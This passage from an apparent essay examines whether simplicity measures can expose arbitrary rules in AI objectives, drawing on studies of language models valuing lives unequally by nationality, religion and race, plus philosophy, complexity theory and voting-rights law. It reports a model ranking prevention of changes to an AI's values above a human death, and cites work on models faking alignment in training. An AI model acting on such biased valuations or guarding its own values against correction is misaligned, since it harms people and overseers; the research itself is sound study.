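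The argument has a limit, because a short label can hide a contrived definition. Virginia's Racial Integrity Act of 1924 defined a white person as someone with no trace of non-white ancestry, but made an exception for people whose only non-white ancestry was American Indian and amounted to one-sixteenth or less. The exception allowed prominent Virginia families who claimed descent from Pocahontas to remain legally white. A bit count that included this definition would have flagged the detail added to apply the rule precisely, but a simpler version without the exception would have been no fairer.

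Deleting the contrived part would not have helped the people the law harmed. If the main distinction has no justification, the law remains unjust even with a shorter list of exceptions.

### How language models trade lives

Language models may contain distinctions of this kind that no developer wrote. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, looked for them by asking models which of two outcomes they would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. The main experiments used 23 models and 500 outcomes, such as receiving a kayak or a fall in global poverty. The researchers usually asked about each pair ten times in each order, because some models favour whichever option comes first.

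They then fitted a Thurstonian model, which gives each outcome $x$ an average utility $\mu_x$ and a variance $\sigma_x^2$, so that the probability of choosing $x$ over $y$ is

$$P(x \succ y) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_x-\mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2}}\right).$$

Here $\Phi$ turns the difference in utility into a probability, which is 50% when the utilities are equal. Larger models' choices fitted this pattern better. For the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle, in which the model preferred $x$ to $y$, $y$ to $z$ and $z$ to $x$.

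To compare lives, the researchers varied how many people each outcome saved and which country they came from. For each country $X$, they fitted a curve $U_X(N) = a_X \ln N + b_X$, where $N$ is the number of people, and used the curves to find the numbers that gave two countries equal utility. For OpenAI's GPT-4o, about ten American lives had the same utility as one Japanese life. Lives in the United States ranked well below those in China, which ranked below those in Pakistan. In a similar test on religion, about ten Christian lives had the same utility as one atheist life.

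This ranking would do well on a test of form because it is consistent and depends on nationality and religion, two of the most familiar categories people have. Mazeika and colleagues also trained linear probes to predict utilities from the models' representations, and in larger models these were nearly as accurate as the utilities fitted directly to the choices. The probes covered the general list of outcomes and not the lives experiment, so they don't prove that a model stores a value for each nationality, but they suggest that a simple probe could find an unjustified ranking. Description length is the one measure that might flag the ranking, since a separate weight for every country makes a long table, but it would not flag a rule that used only one of those weights.

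However, the exchange rate is easy to misread. Suppose the curves for two countries have the same slope $a$. The number of American lives equal to one Japanese life is then

$$N = e^{(b_{\text{Japan}} - b_{\text{US}})/a}.$$

Because $a$ is in the exponent, the rate also depends on how much the model responds to numbers. With an invented slope of $a = 1$ and a denominator of 1 in the first formula, a rate of ten means that the model picks one Japanese life over one American life 99% of the time. With an invented slope of 0.25 and the same denominator, it does so only 72% of the time, and it picks ten lives over one from the *same* country equally often. A tenfold rate can therefore come from a strong preference between nationalities or from a weak one in a model that barely distinguishes ten deaths from one.

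### Whether the ranking survives other questions

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, suspected that the forced choice had produced the ranking. They asked GPT-4o to compare the same 11 countries on two scales. It favoured some countries over others on a four-point scale with no middle option, but chose "No preference" for every pair on a five-point scale. They averaged ratings and did not compute exchange rates, so they replicated only the general pattern.

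The result has two possible explanations. GPT-4o may have had no stable preference and answered arbitrarily when forced to choose, or its training may have taught it to profess equality when the question allows, despite a preference that shows in its choices. Mazeika and colleagues favour something like the second explanation, and argue that a forced choice can register indifference. For example, GPT-4o picked "A" in both orders when the options were a car and $3,000, but consistently took the money at $10,000 and the car at $1,000. If the model always picks "A", averaging over both orders gives each option 50%, which represents indifference. This is a good reply to the charge that forced choices must create a preference, but it doesn't establish whether GPT-4o would follow its professed equality or its forced choices in a real decision.

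The results also depend on how the question is worded. One critic pointed out that a model could take the original question to be about which piece of news is better, and reran the lives experiments with each option also stating who would die. The gaps between nationalities and between religions became much smaller. *Utility Engineering*'s first author replied that the models were meant to read the question as the critic described, as a comparison of states of the world, and added that letting them reason before answering brought the exchange rates much closer to one.

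In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) had five models choose between outcomes while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, or with no task. The overall ranking of 50 outcomes hardly changed, with an average correlation of 0.96 between tasks, where 1 means identical. The outcomes about human lives in seven regions were less stable, with a correlation that averaged 0.71 between the two tasks that differed most.

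For the median pair of outcomes, the ratio of their utilities was 2.47 times as large in one task as in another. This makes it hard to speak of a single rate at which a model trades one outcome for another, though the figure isn't comparable with the tenfold figure for GPT-4o, which is a ratio of lives. For six of the seven regions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing changes to an AI's values above preventing one death there when it was writing a school essay. It did so for none of the regions when it was writing a news article or a Reddit post, or when it had no task.

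Newer models also differ from one another. In October 2025 the pseudonymous blogger arctotherium (2025) reran the exchange-rate code on about a dozen of them in *LLM Exchange Rates Updated*. Claude Sonnet 4.5 ranked countries similarly to GPT-4o, while for Gemini 2.5 Flash the most and least valued nationalities differed by only 33%. GPT-5 was almost perfectly even across countries, but in a test on race its answers valued white people's lives at about a twentieth of anyone else's. The two GPT-5 tests used different questions, one about deaths and the other about curing terminal illness, and Gemini's racial gap shrank to about two to one when the question was about years of healthy life. The post is informal and strongly opinionated, and its author couldn't afford to let the models reason first, but it is a useful warning against testing one feature and assuming that a model treats the others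 equally.

### Changing one feature at a time

If arbitrariness is a missing reason, a reviewer needs a different test. They take a case, change only the feature in question, and see whether the decision changes. If it does, they ask what justifies the difference.

| Rule or clause | Change to the record | Reason for a different decision |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | Mild pneumonia becomes severe | The sicker patient needs the bed more |
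| Informed refusal, or futility | "Refuses treatment" becomes "accepts" | Patients may decide what happens to their bodies |
| Nationality | A Swiss passport becomes a French one | None |
| Tuesday after 1 January 2030 | A Tuesday in 2031 becomes a Wednesday | None |

The decision changes in every row, including the two justified ones, so only the last column separates the justified distinctions from the arbitrary ones. With that column, the test classifies all four correctly. It would also reject the exclusion of foreign nationals, which took only 6 bits and contained no names.

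The substitutions need some care. The refusal counts only if the patient is competent and informed, so the reviewer should also change the case so that the patient is confused, and check that the allocator now offers a bed. The Tuesday clause has no effect until 2030, so moving this week's requests from Monday to Tuesday would not reveal it. If the allocator has learned to infer nationality from the language a patient speaks at home, changing only the passport may not affect its decision. Testing 40 fields one at a time takes 40 kinds of substitution, and testing every pair takes 780 more.

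A learned model's answers also vary for trivial reasons, so the reviewer needs a baseline. If changing the passport changed 12% of decisions, that would be alarming if harmless rewording changed 1% of them, but weak evidence if it changed 11%. Khan and colleagues found a lot of this variation in a hiring task where models compared cover letters with the same content in different cultural tones. Asking for an explanation first significantly shifted the ratings on three of six cultural dimensions, and so did switching the model's role between hiring manager, applicant and career coach.

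Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, used substitution to test whether rankings like GPT-4o's affect a model's work. They first fitted rankings for seven newer models over countries, religions, animal species and policies, and these predicted 94% of held-out choices on average. Each model then wrote essays, translations, grant abstracts and reports on technical failures for imaginary competitions. Two versions of each prompt differed only in what a sponsor would fund if the entry won. For example, the sponsor could fund saving lives of a nationality that the model ranked high in one version, and of a nationality that it ranked low in the other.

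Three language models judged the 8,400 pairs of entries without knowing what the sponsor had promised. The entry with the preferred outcome won 51.2% of the time (95% interval 48.7% to 53.6%), which is consistent with an even split. Entries won 76.8% of the time when the prompt explicitly urged the model to try hard, so the judges could detect better work. The models also wrote worse entries when success would fund something harmful. Their rankings of nationalities and religions therefore seem to have had little or no effect on how well they wrote.

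This is encouraging, but it doesn't show that a model would allocate beds fairly. A model could write equally good essays whoever benefits and still choose unfairly between two patients. Allocating beds requires that choice, so it is closer to the forced choices in *Utility Engineering* than to the competitions. A more direct test would be to change the nationality on patient records and compare the model's bed recommendations.

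### Disagreement about relevance

The difficulty is that someone has to decide which differences are relevant. Bonnie Steinbock, in *Speciesism and the Idea of Equality*, accepts that racism and sexism are wrong but denies that our treatment of animals is the same kind of mistake. The claim that women can't benefit from education is false, so it can't justify keeping them out of school, but the same claim is true of cows and dogs. Steinbock argues that we treat animals differently because they differ from us in ways that could be morally relevant, and not simply because they have fur or feathers.

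Singer could agree about the schools and still ask why a lack of education should make an animal's pain count for less. The two sides can agree on the facts, and agree that different treatment requires a relevant difference, but still disagree about what an AI should do with a laboratory monkey. Substitution would show that the system treats the monkey differently from a child with similar capacities, but not whether it should.

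Asking for reasons can still narrow a dispute by making clear what people disagree about. If a hospital manager says that foreign patients recover less often, a reviewer can check the records. If the manager says that taxpayers should come first, the reviewer can point out that some foreign residents pay tax and some citizens don't. A clause about nationality fits neither argument well. The manager may then argue that a state owes more to its own citizens, a claim some philosophers defend for certain benefits.

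Measures of form also rest on moral views, as the choice of basic terms showed. Asking for reasons makes those views explicit, so people can argue with them.

### Reasons that come too easily

A fluent language model can defend almost anything, which is a problem for a reviewer who asks one to supply reasons for thousands of distinctions. The critic who reworded the lives experiment also asked GPT-4o-mini to choose between saving a Muslim from terminal illness and receiving $30. In one order, it chose the money, with the explanation that this was a tangible benefit. With the options swapped, it chose to save the life, with the explanation that a life has profound implications for the person's community. *Utility Engineering*'s first author couldn't reproduce the choice of the money, and the critic's own results varied from run to run. Still, the order of the options seems to have determined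 the model's choices, so if these explanations are typical, such explanations reveal little about why a model chooses as it does.

Another reason for caution is Trhlik and colleagues' finding that models writing news articles committed to one of the two outcomes about halfway through their reasoning. The text after that point therefore could not have led them to it.

A reviewer can test a stated reason by making a second substitution, as Rachels did with intelligence. Suppose an allocator turns away Swiss patients, and its stated reason is that they have good hospitals at home. The reviewer can test it with the case of a Swiss patient who has lived abroad for 30 years and can't travel. If the allocator still turns the patient away, the stated reason did not determine the decision. The reviewer can also try a French patient with an excellent hospital across the road. If that patient gets a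 bed, the allocator is not applying the stated reason to anyone else.

This catches invented reasons but not bad ones. A hospital that really does exclude foreigners to save money might pass every such check.

### Lines that could have been elsewhere

An age of majority causes a different problem. Someone who turns 18 tomorrow can't sign a contract today, though nothing relevant about them will change overnight. If a reviewer moves the birthday by one day, the decision changes and nobody can say why that day should matter. The law therefore seems to fail the test, as do the extra safeguards that OpenAI's specification gives to users under 18.

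The usual answer is to separate the reason for having a line from the reason for its exact position. We care about maturity, but judging it person by person would be slow, expensive and open to prejudice, so we use a fixed age as a rough substitute that everyone can know in advance.

This reason only loosely determines the number, as an invented example shows. The example has 1,000 people at each age from 16 to 20. The share who are mature enough to sign contracts is 30% at 16, 45% at 17, 55% at 18, 70% at 19 and 80% at 20. The law makes a mistake when it treats a mature person as a child or an immature person as an adult.

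| Age at which people count as adults | Mistakes among 5,000 people |
|---|---|
| 16 | 2,200 |
| 17 | 1,800 |
| 18 | 1,700 |
| 19 | 1,800 |
| 20 | 2,200 |
| 21 | 2,800 |

Treating all 5,000 as adults causes 500 more mistakes than a line at 18, and treating them all as children causes 1,100 more. Moving the line by a year adds only 100. There is a good reason to have a line near 18, but hardly any reason to prefer 18 to 17 or 19 if the two kinds of mistake matter equally. A reviewer should therefore ask for a reason for the line and evidence that its position falls within the range that the reason supports. The nationality clause lacks a reason for its line, because there is no gradual difference between Swiss and French patients that a passport could stand in for.

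When the reasons for drawing a line don't settle exactly where it goes, its form can matter. A law that set the age at 18 years and 137 days would cause about as many mistakes as one that set it at 18, but people would wonder whom it was meant to benefit. The extra digits would raise a bit count, as they do for the risk score of 0.02234, though less reliably if the law counted in days, since 18 years is itself about 6,575 days.

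## How far the verdict depends on the language of description

An age limit of 18 years looks less round when written in days, although only the unit has changed. If every measure of simplicity depends on the wording in this way, a flag may mean only that the reviewer's vocabulary has no short word for what the clause covers.

### Green for speakers of grue

Goodman gave grue a partner, bleen. An object is bleen if someone observes it before 1 January 2030 and it is blue, or if nobody observes it before then and it is green. Now imagine someone who learned "grue" and "bleen" as a child and has no word for green. We would have to tell them that an object is green if either

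- someone observes it before 1 January 2030 and it is grue, or
- nobody observes it before then and it is bleen.

This definition has the same form as our definition of grue, except that "green" is now the word defined by reference to a date. As Scorzato (2025) recounts in *A not-too-simple solution to Goodman's New Riddle of induction*, Goodman argued that we could treat grue and bleen as the fundamental pair. Each speaker can complain that the other's words are contrived, and there is no logical reason to prefer either speaker's words.

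The hospital's rules have the same symmetry. Let a patient's "teverity" equal their severity, except that it equals minus their severity if the request arrives on a Tuesday after 1 January 2030. Ranking by teverity puts those Tuesday patients last, but in a code with teverity as a basic feature, this rule contains no exception. The fair rule of ranking by severity now needs one, because severity equals teverity except on Tuesdays after 1 January 2030, when it equals minus teverity.

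Even a smaller change upsets the bit counts. Suppose we replace one of the code's 16 features, one that none of our clauses uses, with "filed on a Tuesday after 1 January 2030".

| Clause | Bits in the original code | Bits in the new code |
|---|---|---|
| Nationality | 12 | 12 |
| Informed refusal, or futility | 24 | 24 |
| Tuesday after 1 January 2030 | 29.8 | 6 |

The Tuesday clause goes from the longest of the three to the shortest. A threshold of 25 bits no longer flags anything, and a threshold of 11 bits flags everything except the Tuesday clause.

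Ebtekar and colleagues give an arithmetical version. In their puzzle about numbers from 0 to 18, the obvious rule $f_1(x) = x$ fits the three observations, but so does

$$f_2(x) = x^3 - 4x^2 - 6x + 9,$$

if we keep only the remainder after dividing by 19. The first rule maps 0 to 0 and the second maps it to 9. We might prefer $f_1$ because it belongs to a small family, the 361 rules of the form $a_1x + a_0$. But $f_2$ belongs to the family $x^3 - 4x^2 + a_1x + a_0$, which also has 361 members. The second family looks rigged to us, but counting its members doesn't reveal that.

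They also point out that one can turn any set of prior probabilities into a code by giving each hypothesis with probability $\nu$ a codeword of about $\log_2(1/\nu)$ bits. Any preference can therefore pass as a preference for short descriptions. A clerk who thinks it very likely that hospitals should turn away foreigners can use a code in which that rule is very short.

### Why the invariance theorem gives little help

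Mathematicians have a standard answer to this worry. Kolmogorov complexity uses general-purpose languages, and any such language can imitate any other. If the shortest Python program for a string is 500 bits long, a programmer who uses LISP can write a Python interpreter in LISP and feed it those 500 bits. The LISP description is then longer by at most the length of the interpreter, which is the same for every string. The trick also works in the other direction, so for any two languages there is a constant $c$ such that

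$$|K_1(x) - K_2(x)| \le c \quad \text{for every string } x.$$

This is the invariance theorem. *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) uses the same pair of languages as an example and says that the constant may be large but is irrelevant for long enough strings. Kolmogorov also had long strings in mind. According to *Is Randomness "Native" to Computer Science?* (2008), his example was the text of *War and Peace*.

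The constant matters much more for a clause than for a novel as long as *War and Peace*. Suppose it is 10,000 bits. The novel's shortest description probably takes millions of bits, so changing the language would alter that length by less than 1%. For a clause that takes 30 bits in one language, the theorem guarantees only that it takes no more than 10,030 in the other. *LT^2C^2* (2013), which deals with short sequences, calls the choice of machine "a fundamental problem" and notes that any given sequence has minimal complexity on some machine. *Towards a stable definition of Kolmogorov-Chaitin complexity* (2008) explains how to build such a machine by adding a rule to an ordinary one, so that a certain very short program stands for a certain long one. The new machine can still compute everything the old one could, but it may reverse which of two strings is simpler.

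Our small code isn't a general-purpose language, but the new feature had the same effect on it. The Tuesday clause is 23.8 bits shorter in the new code, a difference of about four times the clause's length in that code.

The constant does not necessarily cancel when a reviewer compares two clauses. One clause can get longer while the other gets shorter, so the gap between them can change by as much as $2c$. The justified exception is 5.8 bits shorter than the Tuesday clause in the original code but 18 bits longer in the new one. The constant can matter even if a complete specification is as long as a novel, because a clause's length is the difference between the specification's length with the clause and without it. A constant that hardly affects either total can be far larger than that difference.

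Carlsmith, in a report on whether AI systems might fake good behaviour during training, finds it unclear when these constants matter. He suspects that people who ignore them often assume "simplicity realism", the view that simplicity is objective and that different measures all track it imperfectly. He doesn't want to assume this himself, though his impression is that different measures often agree. They may agree because people with similar needs invented the languages. For example, English, French and Python all lack a word for late Tuesdays because nobody has needed one. This kind of agreement could still be useful to a reviewer, but it would reflect what people find worth naming.

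### Any theory in one equation

The same trick can shrink an entire theory to a few symbols. Take each of its equations, $A = B$, and rewrite it as $A - B = 0$. For an assumption in words, introduce a quantity that is 0 if the assumption is true and 1 if it is false. Then add up the squares of all these quantities and call the total $\Xi$. The sum is zero only if every part is zero, so the whole theory becomes

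$$\Xi = 0.$$

Scorzato notes that many people have pointed out this trick, including Richard Feynman in his physics lectures. The trick leaves a theory with only one assumption, so any attempt to count the theory's assumptions, or to separate the ad hoc ones from the rest, fails.

AI developers routinely use something like this. The objective "Choose the answer with the highest reward" is very short, and its length stays the same whatever distinctions the reward model contains.

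Scorzato answers that we have less freedom in choosing what we can measure than in choosing our words. He requires a theory to list the basic quantities it assumes people can measure directly, and how precisely. He also requires a direct measurement to give a central value and a single convex region of uncertainty around it. For example, a thermometer might show that a room is at 20 degrees, give or take one. A report that the room is at either 20 or 30 degrees, but nothing in between, must come from combining several readings or working the answer out from something else.

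Grue fails this requirement. Suppose a jeweller first sees a stone around midnight at the start of 2030. Her instrument shows it is green, within some margin, and her clock may be a few minutes off. On a graph of colour against time, her uncertainty fills one box. If the graph uses grue and bleen instead, the box splits in two, because the stone is grue if she saw it before midnight and bleen if she saw it after. She could draw a bigger box around both pieces, but it would include possibilities she has ruled out, such as a bleen stone seen before midnight, or she could keep only one piece and claim more precision than she has.

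Scorzato thinks that an instrument for detecting grue directly would need new laws of physics and at least one new basic quantity. That quantity couldn't replace colour, because the grue theory would also have to describe things that stay green after the cutoff. The grue theory would therefore be longer than the ordinary one.

He defines a theory's epistemic complexity as the length of its assumptions in their shortest equivalent formulation:

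$$\mathcal{C}(M) = \min_{M' \equiv M} \text{length}\,[P(M')].$$

Here $P(M')$ stands for the assumptions of formulation $M'$. Two formulations are equivalent only if they follow logically from each other and make the same things measurable with the same precision. The single equation normally fails the second condition, so it no longer counts as a rewording. Scorzato claims that nobody has published a case where the theory selected by this measure differs from the one supported by a broad scientific consensus.

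### What could play the part of measurement in ethics

Scorzato also applies the idea to exceptions. According to a joke conspiracy theory, the German city of Bielefeld doesn't exist. Its supporters have to believe that people rarely lie, except those who say they have lived in Bielefeld, who lie all the time. They could hide the exception by defining "Ξ-people" as everyone except those alleged residents, and then say simply that Ξ-people rarely lie. But to use this word throughout history and science, they would need every survey on every topic to record whether the respondent had lived in Bielefeld, and those records don't exist.

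A hospital could likewise define "Ξ-patients" as everyone except those whose requests arrive on a Tuesday after 1 January 2030, and then admit Ξ-patients by severity. This hospital does have the records to apply that definition, because it stamps a date on every request. It also records nationality on its admission form. Scorzato observes that past theories affect which features people record, and past prejudices do too. For example, if a government asks for race on every form, race becomes one of the easiest features to look up.

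The justified exception, however, relies on competence and futility, which no instrument measures. If we limited the basic terms to what a nurse can read off a monitor or a form, competence and futility would need long definitions, while nationality would not.

Another candidate is trained judgement. A doctor who assesses a patient's competence may be unsure whether he is just above or below the line, but she won't usually conclude that he is either perfectly lucid or unconscious. Her uncertainty forms one connected range, as Scorzato requires. We could measure her precision by how closely other doctors agree with her. But clerks who share a prejudice may also agree closely about who looks "disreputable", and unlike physicists, they won't learn from failed predictions that they are wrong.

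We could also restrict the basic terms to ways a decision affects people, such as pain, lost years of life and whether they get what they asked for. The description of informed refusal would then be fairly short, and nationality would need a definition. This seems the most promising choice, but it is a moral one because it assumes that a person's welfare and wishes matter and their nationality doesn't, which is what the measure was supposed to help us find out.

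### How few bits separate good objectives from bad ones

Even in a language that everyone accepts, a bad objective may be about as short as a good one. Suppose the hospital's code uses one bit to say whether the highest or the lowest score comes first. "Severity, lowest first" is then as long as the correct rule, "severity, highest first", but it gives the beds to the people who need them least.

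This is an instance of a more general argument, which a grid of hidden mines can illustrate. For every square, either that square or its mirror image across the diagonal hides a mine. If a program picks a safe square, adding an instruction to swap the square's two coordinates makes it pick a mine. If the addition takes $k$ bits, then for every safe program there is an unsafe one at most $k$ bits longer, so safe programs can't be much simpler than unsafe ones. If we choose programs at random and halve a program's probability for each extra bit, the unsafe ones together have at least $2^{-k}$ times the probability of the safe ones. For $k = 10$ that is about a thousandth, which is a weak guarantee. The argument also depends on the mirror-image condition, and developers don't write objectives at random. Still, a 10-bit addition can reverse what an objective does, and a threshold of 25 bits would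 miss it.

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, by Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann, concerns a system that tries to learn what a person wants by watching them. Because people make mistakes, the system has to infer both the reward $R$ that the person cares about and the planner $p$, which stands for all the reasoning and bias that turn this reward into behaviour. If $\pi$ is what the person would do in every situation, any pair with $p(R) = \pi$ fits the evidence perfectly.

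The argument starts from the fact that every reward fits, since the planner might ignore the reward and produce $\pi$ regardless. The natural remedy is to pick the pair with the shortest description. But three absurd explanations are very short:

- the person wants nothing and simply behaves this way;
- the person wants to do exactly what they do at each moment, and succeeds;
- the person wants to avoid everything they do, and always fails.

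Each of these pairs takes only slightly more bits than $\pi$ itself. No pair can be much shorter than $\pi$, because anyone who has the pair can produce $\pi$ by applying the planner to the reward. The absurd explanations are therefore among the shortest available. Reversing both the true reward and the planner's attitude to it also leaves the behaviour unchanged, so the person's real values and their exact opposite have descriptions of about the same length.

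Suppose a clerk turns away Swiss patients. He may want to exclude them, he may want to treat everyone alike but misread their insurance forms, or he may want to favour them but consistently do the opposite. The records are the same in all three cases, but a system that carried out his wishes would act differently in each.

Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the true explanation is longer than the absurd ones. A full account of someone's biases would have to include, for instance, why irrelevant numbers affect what they will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine.

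A critic replied on a forum that this shows the true pair is complex, but not that it is more complex than the behaviour. Perhaps the shortest way to generate everything a person does is to start with what they want and how they reason. In that case, spelling out $\pi$ inside any of the absurd explanations would mean writing out the true planner and reward first, so a search for the shortest pair would find the true pair before the absurd ones. The critic didn't believe this hypothesis but thought the paper had failed to rule it out. The critic also worried that the argument proved too much. Physicists divide events into laws and starting conditions, and one could invent absurd pairs there too, yet favouring simple explanations seems to work well in physics.

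One of the paper's authors answered that the true pair generates behaviour and also determines how far each action falls short of what the person wants. Its description must therefore be longer than a description of the behaviour alone, unless there is a simple way to calculate people's mistakes from what they do, and nobody has found one. He also thought physics was different. A physicist with unlimited data and computing power could predict everything and would have no work left, but someone who could predict everything a person did would still have to decide which actions were mistakes.

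This answer makes the critic's hypothesis less likely but doesn't refute it, since failing to find a simple calculation is only modest evidence that none exists. But even if the critic is right, the reversed values are only a few bits longer than the true ones. If the difference is 10 bits and we halve a pair's probability for each extra bit, the odds are 1,024 to 1 in favor of the true values. In a language whose basic planner always fails, however, the odds could be 1,024 to 1 the other way, and no observation of the person would change them.

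The theorem depends on the choice of language. Armstrong and Mindermann concede that someone could invent a language in which the string "0" stands for the true pair and every other pair has an extremely long description. They exclude it by considering only "reasonable" languages, in which a few basic operations, such as reversing a reward, have short descriptions. What counts as short is a matter of intuition. Their remedy is to add normative assumptions about what people are likely to want and what counts as a mistake, which observation alone can't supply.

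The difference in simplicity between goals may be small in trained models too. Carlsmith imagines a model with $2^{50}$ concepts, about a quadrillion. We could give each a different 50-bit label, so pointing to the average concept need take no more than 50 bits. At one parameter per bit, those 50 parameters would be a twenty-billionth of a model with a trillion parameters. He doubts that a model that already understands both pleasure and *wabi-sabi*, a Japanese ideal of imperfect beauty, would need many more parameters to pursue *wabi-sabi* than to pursue pleasure. He warns against relying on this picture of labels, but if it is even roughly right, a clause about consent and a clause about disreputable patients would be about equally short for such a model.

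### Choosing the language first

Reviewers have to choose a language, but they can do so before anyone writes the clauses. The hospital could publish its 16 features and the length of each symbol, and compare clauses only within that code. If developers later added a word, the length of its definition would count toward the first clause that used it, as with moral terms. The first clause to use a new word for late Tuesdays would take 33.8 bits, compared with 29.8 bits without the word.

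The argument that long clauses need explaining holds if the developer has to accept a published code. Any language has room for only a few short descriptions, and in the hospital's code only 16 exceptions can take 6 bits. Adding a word for every possible clause wouldn't make them all short to describe. Ebtekar and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary library that contains every possible 410-page book, where the directions to a book would be as complex as its text. A developer who chose both the clause and the code could give any clause a short description. With a published code, a clause's length doesn't depend on the developer's choice of words, and two reviewers will get the same count. The hospital can also track how its objective grows from one version to the next.

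It doesn't support the claim that one clause is simpler than another in itself, and someone still has to choose the code. Entrenchment and Lewis's naturalness are two ways to choose it. Scorzato defends ordinary scientific language as a working standard, because real theories are too large to rewrite radically, and doing so might not make them much simpler. Ebtekar and colleagues would measure length from an "information vantage point", which includes everything the reader already has. For example, "Text of *Hamlet*" is a complete description of the play for a reader who knows it.

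A description written from a hospital's vantage point might draw on medical textbooks and the law, so it could replace the long definition of "competent" with a short reference. But "white, as defined in Virginia's 1924 Act" would also be short, so the reviewer would still have to look up the definition behind each reference.

Another precaution is to have several teams write codes independently. If a clause is long in all of them, the flag doesn't depend on one team's vocabulary. If its length varies a lot, the reviewer can look for the word responsible. In the clause about disreputable patients, that word is "disreputable", which expresses the prejudice. But teams from the same society would probably all have a short word for nationality, so comparing their codes wouldn't draw attention to the clause about nationality.

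## What an irregular boundary is evidence of

A reviewer may learn something about the person who wrote a contrived clause, even if the contrivance itself does no harm. An irregular boundary is evidence of a bad purpose if people with bad purposes draw such boundaries more often than people with good ones, and the strength of the evidence depends on how much more often they do.

### A category that predicts badly

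In *Unnatural Categories Are Optimized for Deception*, Zack Davis (2021) argues that the evidence can be strong. Davis starts from the idea that categories help people predict things they haven't observed. Suppose someone picks a whole number from 1 to 8 and we have to guess it. Guessing 4.5 gives an average squared error of 5.25. Learning whether the number is odd or even rules out half the possibilities, which is one bit of information, but only reduces the error to 5. Learning whether the number is above or below 4.5 also provides one bit, but reduces the error to 1.25, so it is much more useful to anyone who only needs to be roughly right.

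Davis then imagines a factory that sorts two kinds of object. Bleggs are blue, egg-shaped and contain the metal vanadium, while rubes are red cubes with no vanadium. A classifier labels each object, and other machines use the label to decide how to handle it. Natural labels, which separate bleggs from rubes, reduce the expected squared error in predicting an object's colour, shape and vanadium content from 13.63 to 1.38. If an engineer redraws the boundary so that it zigzags, the error falls only to 4.12, and the ore-processing machine wears out its drills on rubes.

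The engineer more likely chose the zigzag boundary for money than out of a simple liking for it. Davis finds it hard to see where such a liking would come from, and points out that we could explain any behaviour this way. In the likelier explanation, the engineer owns part of the firm that supplies the objects, and the factory pays that firm $2 for everything labelled a blegg and $1 for everything labelled a rube. Davis scores each set of labels by its squared error minus the supplier's revenue in cents, so lower is better. The natural labels score −142.62 and the zigzag ones −151.57, so the zigzag boundary works well for the engineer even though it made no sense for the factory.

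Similarly, a reviewer can ask what problem a boundary in an objective would solve. If the hospital's Tuesday clause seems pointless, the reviewer might discover that a new inspection scheme will count the patients on each ward every Wednesday morning, starting in 2030.

### Open boundaries and harmless ones

Davis holds that using a bad category can amount to lying. In one example, a seller's receipt lists 60 gold bars and 20 silver ones, although the delivery contains 40 of each. In the first version, the seller lies, and the buyer, who is used to this, expects a third of the "gold" to be silver. In the second, the seller tells the truth but counts silver bars with odd serial numbers as "gold", and the buyer knows it. The receipt, the metal and the buyer's expectations are the same in both versions, so Davis sees no functional difference.

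A commenter objected that someone who states their boundary openly deceives nobody, because listeners can allow for it. Davis asked in reply whether a lie also stops being deceptive once the listener expects it. Another commenter pointed out that if I announce that "book" will now include vegan chocolate bars, people still have a fair idea of what I mean. They don't if I say only that it will include a few random other things, which I can change whenever I like. So a published definition restricts the speaker in a way that a habit of lying doesn't.

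This limits how far Davis's argument applies to objectives. If the hospital publishes the Tuesday clause in full, it misleads no one, although it still turns people away for no reason. The argument works better when a familiar word hides the boundary. A patient who reads that the hospital admits "eligible" patients by severity will wrongly predict who gets admitted if the definition of "eligible" contains the Tuesday clause.

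Some odd categories also serve harmless purposes. One commenter imagined a "neural fireplace", a device that makes everyone in a house hallucinate a fire. If people like it as much as a wood-burning or electric fireplace, they might use one word for all three when talking to an architect, though the category would look strange to an engineer who studies heat and light. Another commenter noted that if bleggs with even shape scores were hard and those with odd scores were soft, a zigzag category might be best for setting the drill.

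Davis accepts that the right category depends on what people want to predict and, like Yudkowsky, uses poisons as an example. The hospital's exception for informed refusal or futility also stops looking irregular once we consider what patients want and can benefit from. Before inferring a bad purpose, a reviewer therefore has to consider whether the boundary is simple in terms of something they haven't thought to measure.

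### How courts have used the shape of a district

Courts have long faced the same problem with electoral districts. The Polsby–Popper score measures how compact a district is by comparing its area $A$ with its perimeter $P$:

$$PP = \frac{4\pi A}{P^2}.$$

A circle scores 1, the maximum, and a square scores about 0.79. A straight strip 160 miles long and half a mile wide would score about 0.01. Alexeev and Mixon (2017) recount in *An impossibility theorem for gerrymandering* that Polsby and Popper wanted an enforceable standard, such as extra scrutiny for any district below 0.2, that would "make the gerrymanderer's life a living hell". A low score would therefore be a reason to examine a district, but not proof that it was gerrymandered.

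North Carolina's District 12 was about 160 miles long and, for much of its length, no wider than the motorway it followed. The legislature drew it after the US Attorney General objected to a plan with only one majority-Black district. Five residents sued, alleging that the state had separated voters by race. In *Shaw v. Reno* (1993), the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that they had a valid claim. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor wrote that the Constitution doesn't require compact districts, but that "appearances do matter". She reasoned that a district can be so irregular that the only rational explanation is an effort to segregate voters.

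One precedent O'Connor discussed is closer to an AI objective because it concerned a clause rather than a map. A statute required voters to pass a literacy test, but exempted anyone who had been entitled to vote on or before 1 January 1866, along with their descendants. The clause didn't mention race. The Court struck it down in 1915 because it could find no reason for the exemption except to get around the Fifteenth Amendment, which bans racial discrimination in voting. Only that motive explained the date, since few Black Americans could vote before 1866. A test for dates would have flagged the clause, and asking why the cutoff was 1866 rather than 1876 would have led a reviewer to its purpose.

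An irregular shape isn't necessary to prove a bad purpose. In *Miller v. Johnson* (1995), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled that challengers don't have to show that a district's shape is bizarre before they can bring a case. Georgia offered other explanations for a majority-Black district, but the Court upheld the finding that race was the predominant reason for it. A regularly shaped district can therefore fail a test of whether race was the predominant reason for it, just as the short nationality clause fails a test of reasons.

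An irregular shape also doesn't prove which purpose someone had. In a 1996 decision about other contorted districts, the U.S. Supreme Court considered the argument that legislators had drawn them to protect sitting politicians. It concluded that race had more influence, partly because the legislators had used race as a stand-in for political characteristics. Either motive could have produced strange shapes, so the Court couldn't have decided between them from the shapes alone.

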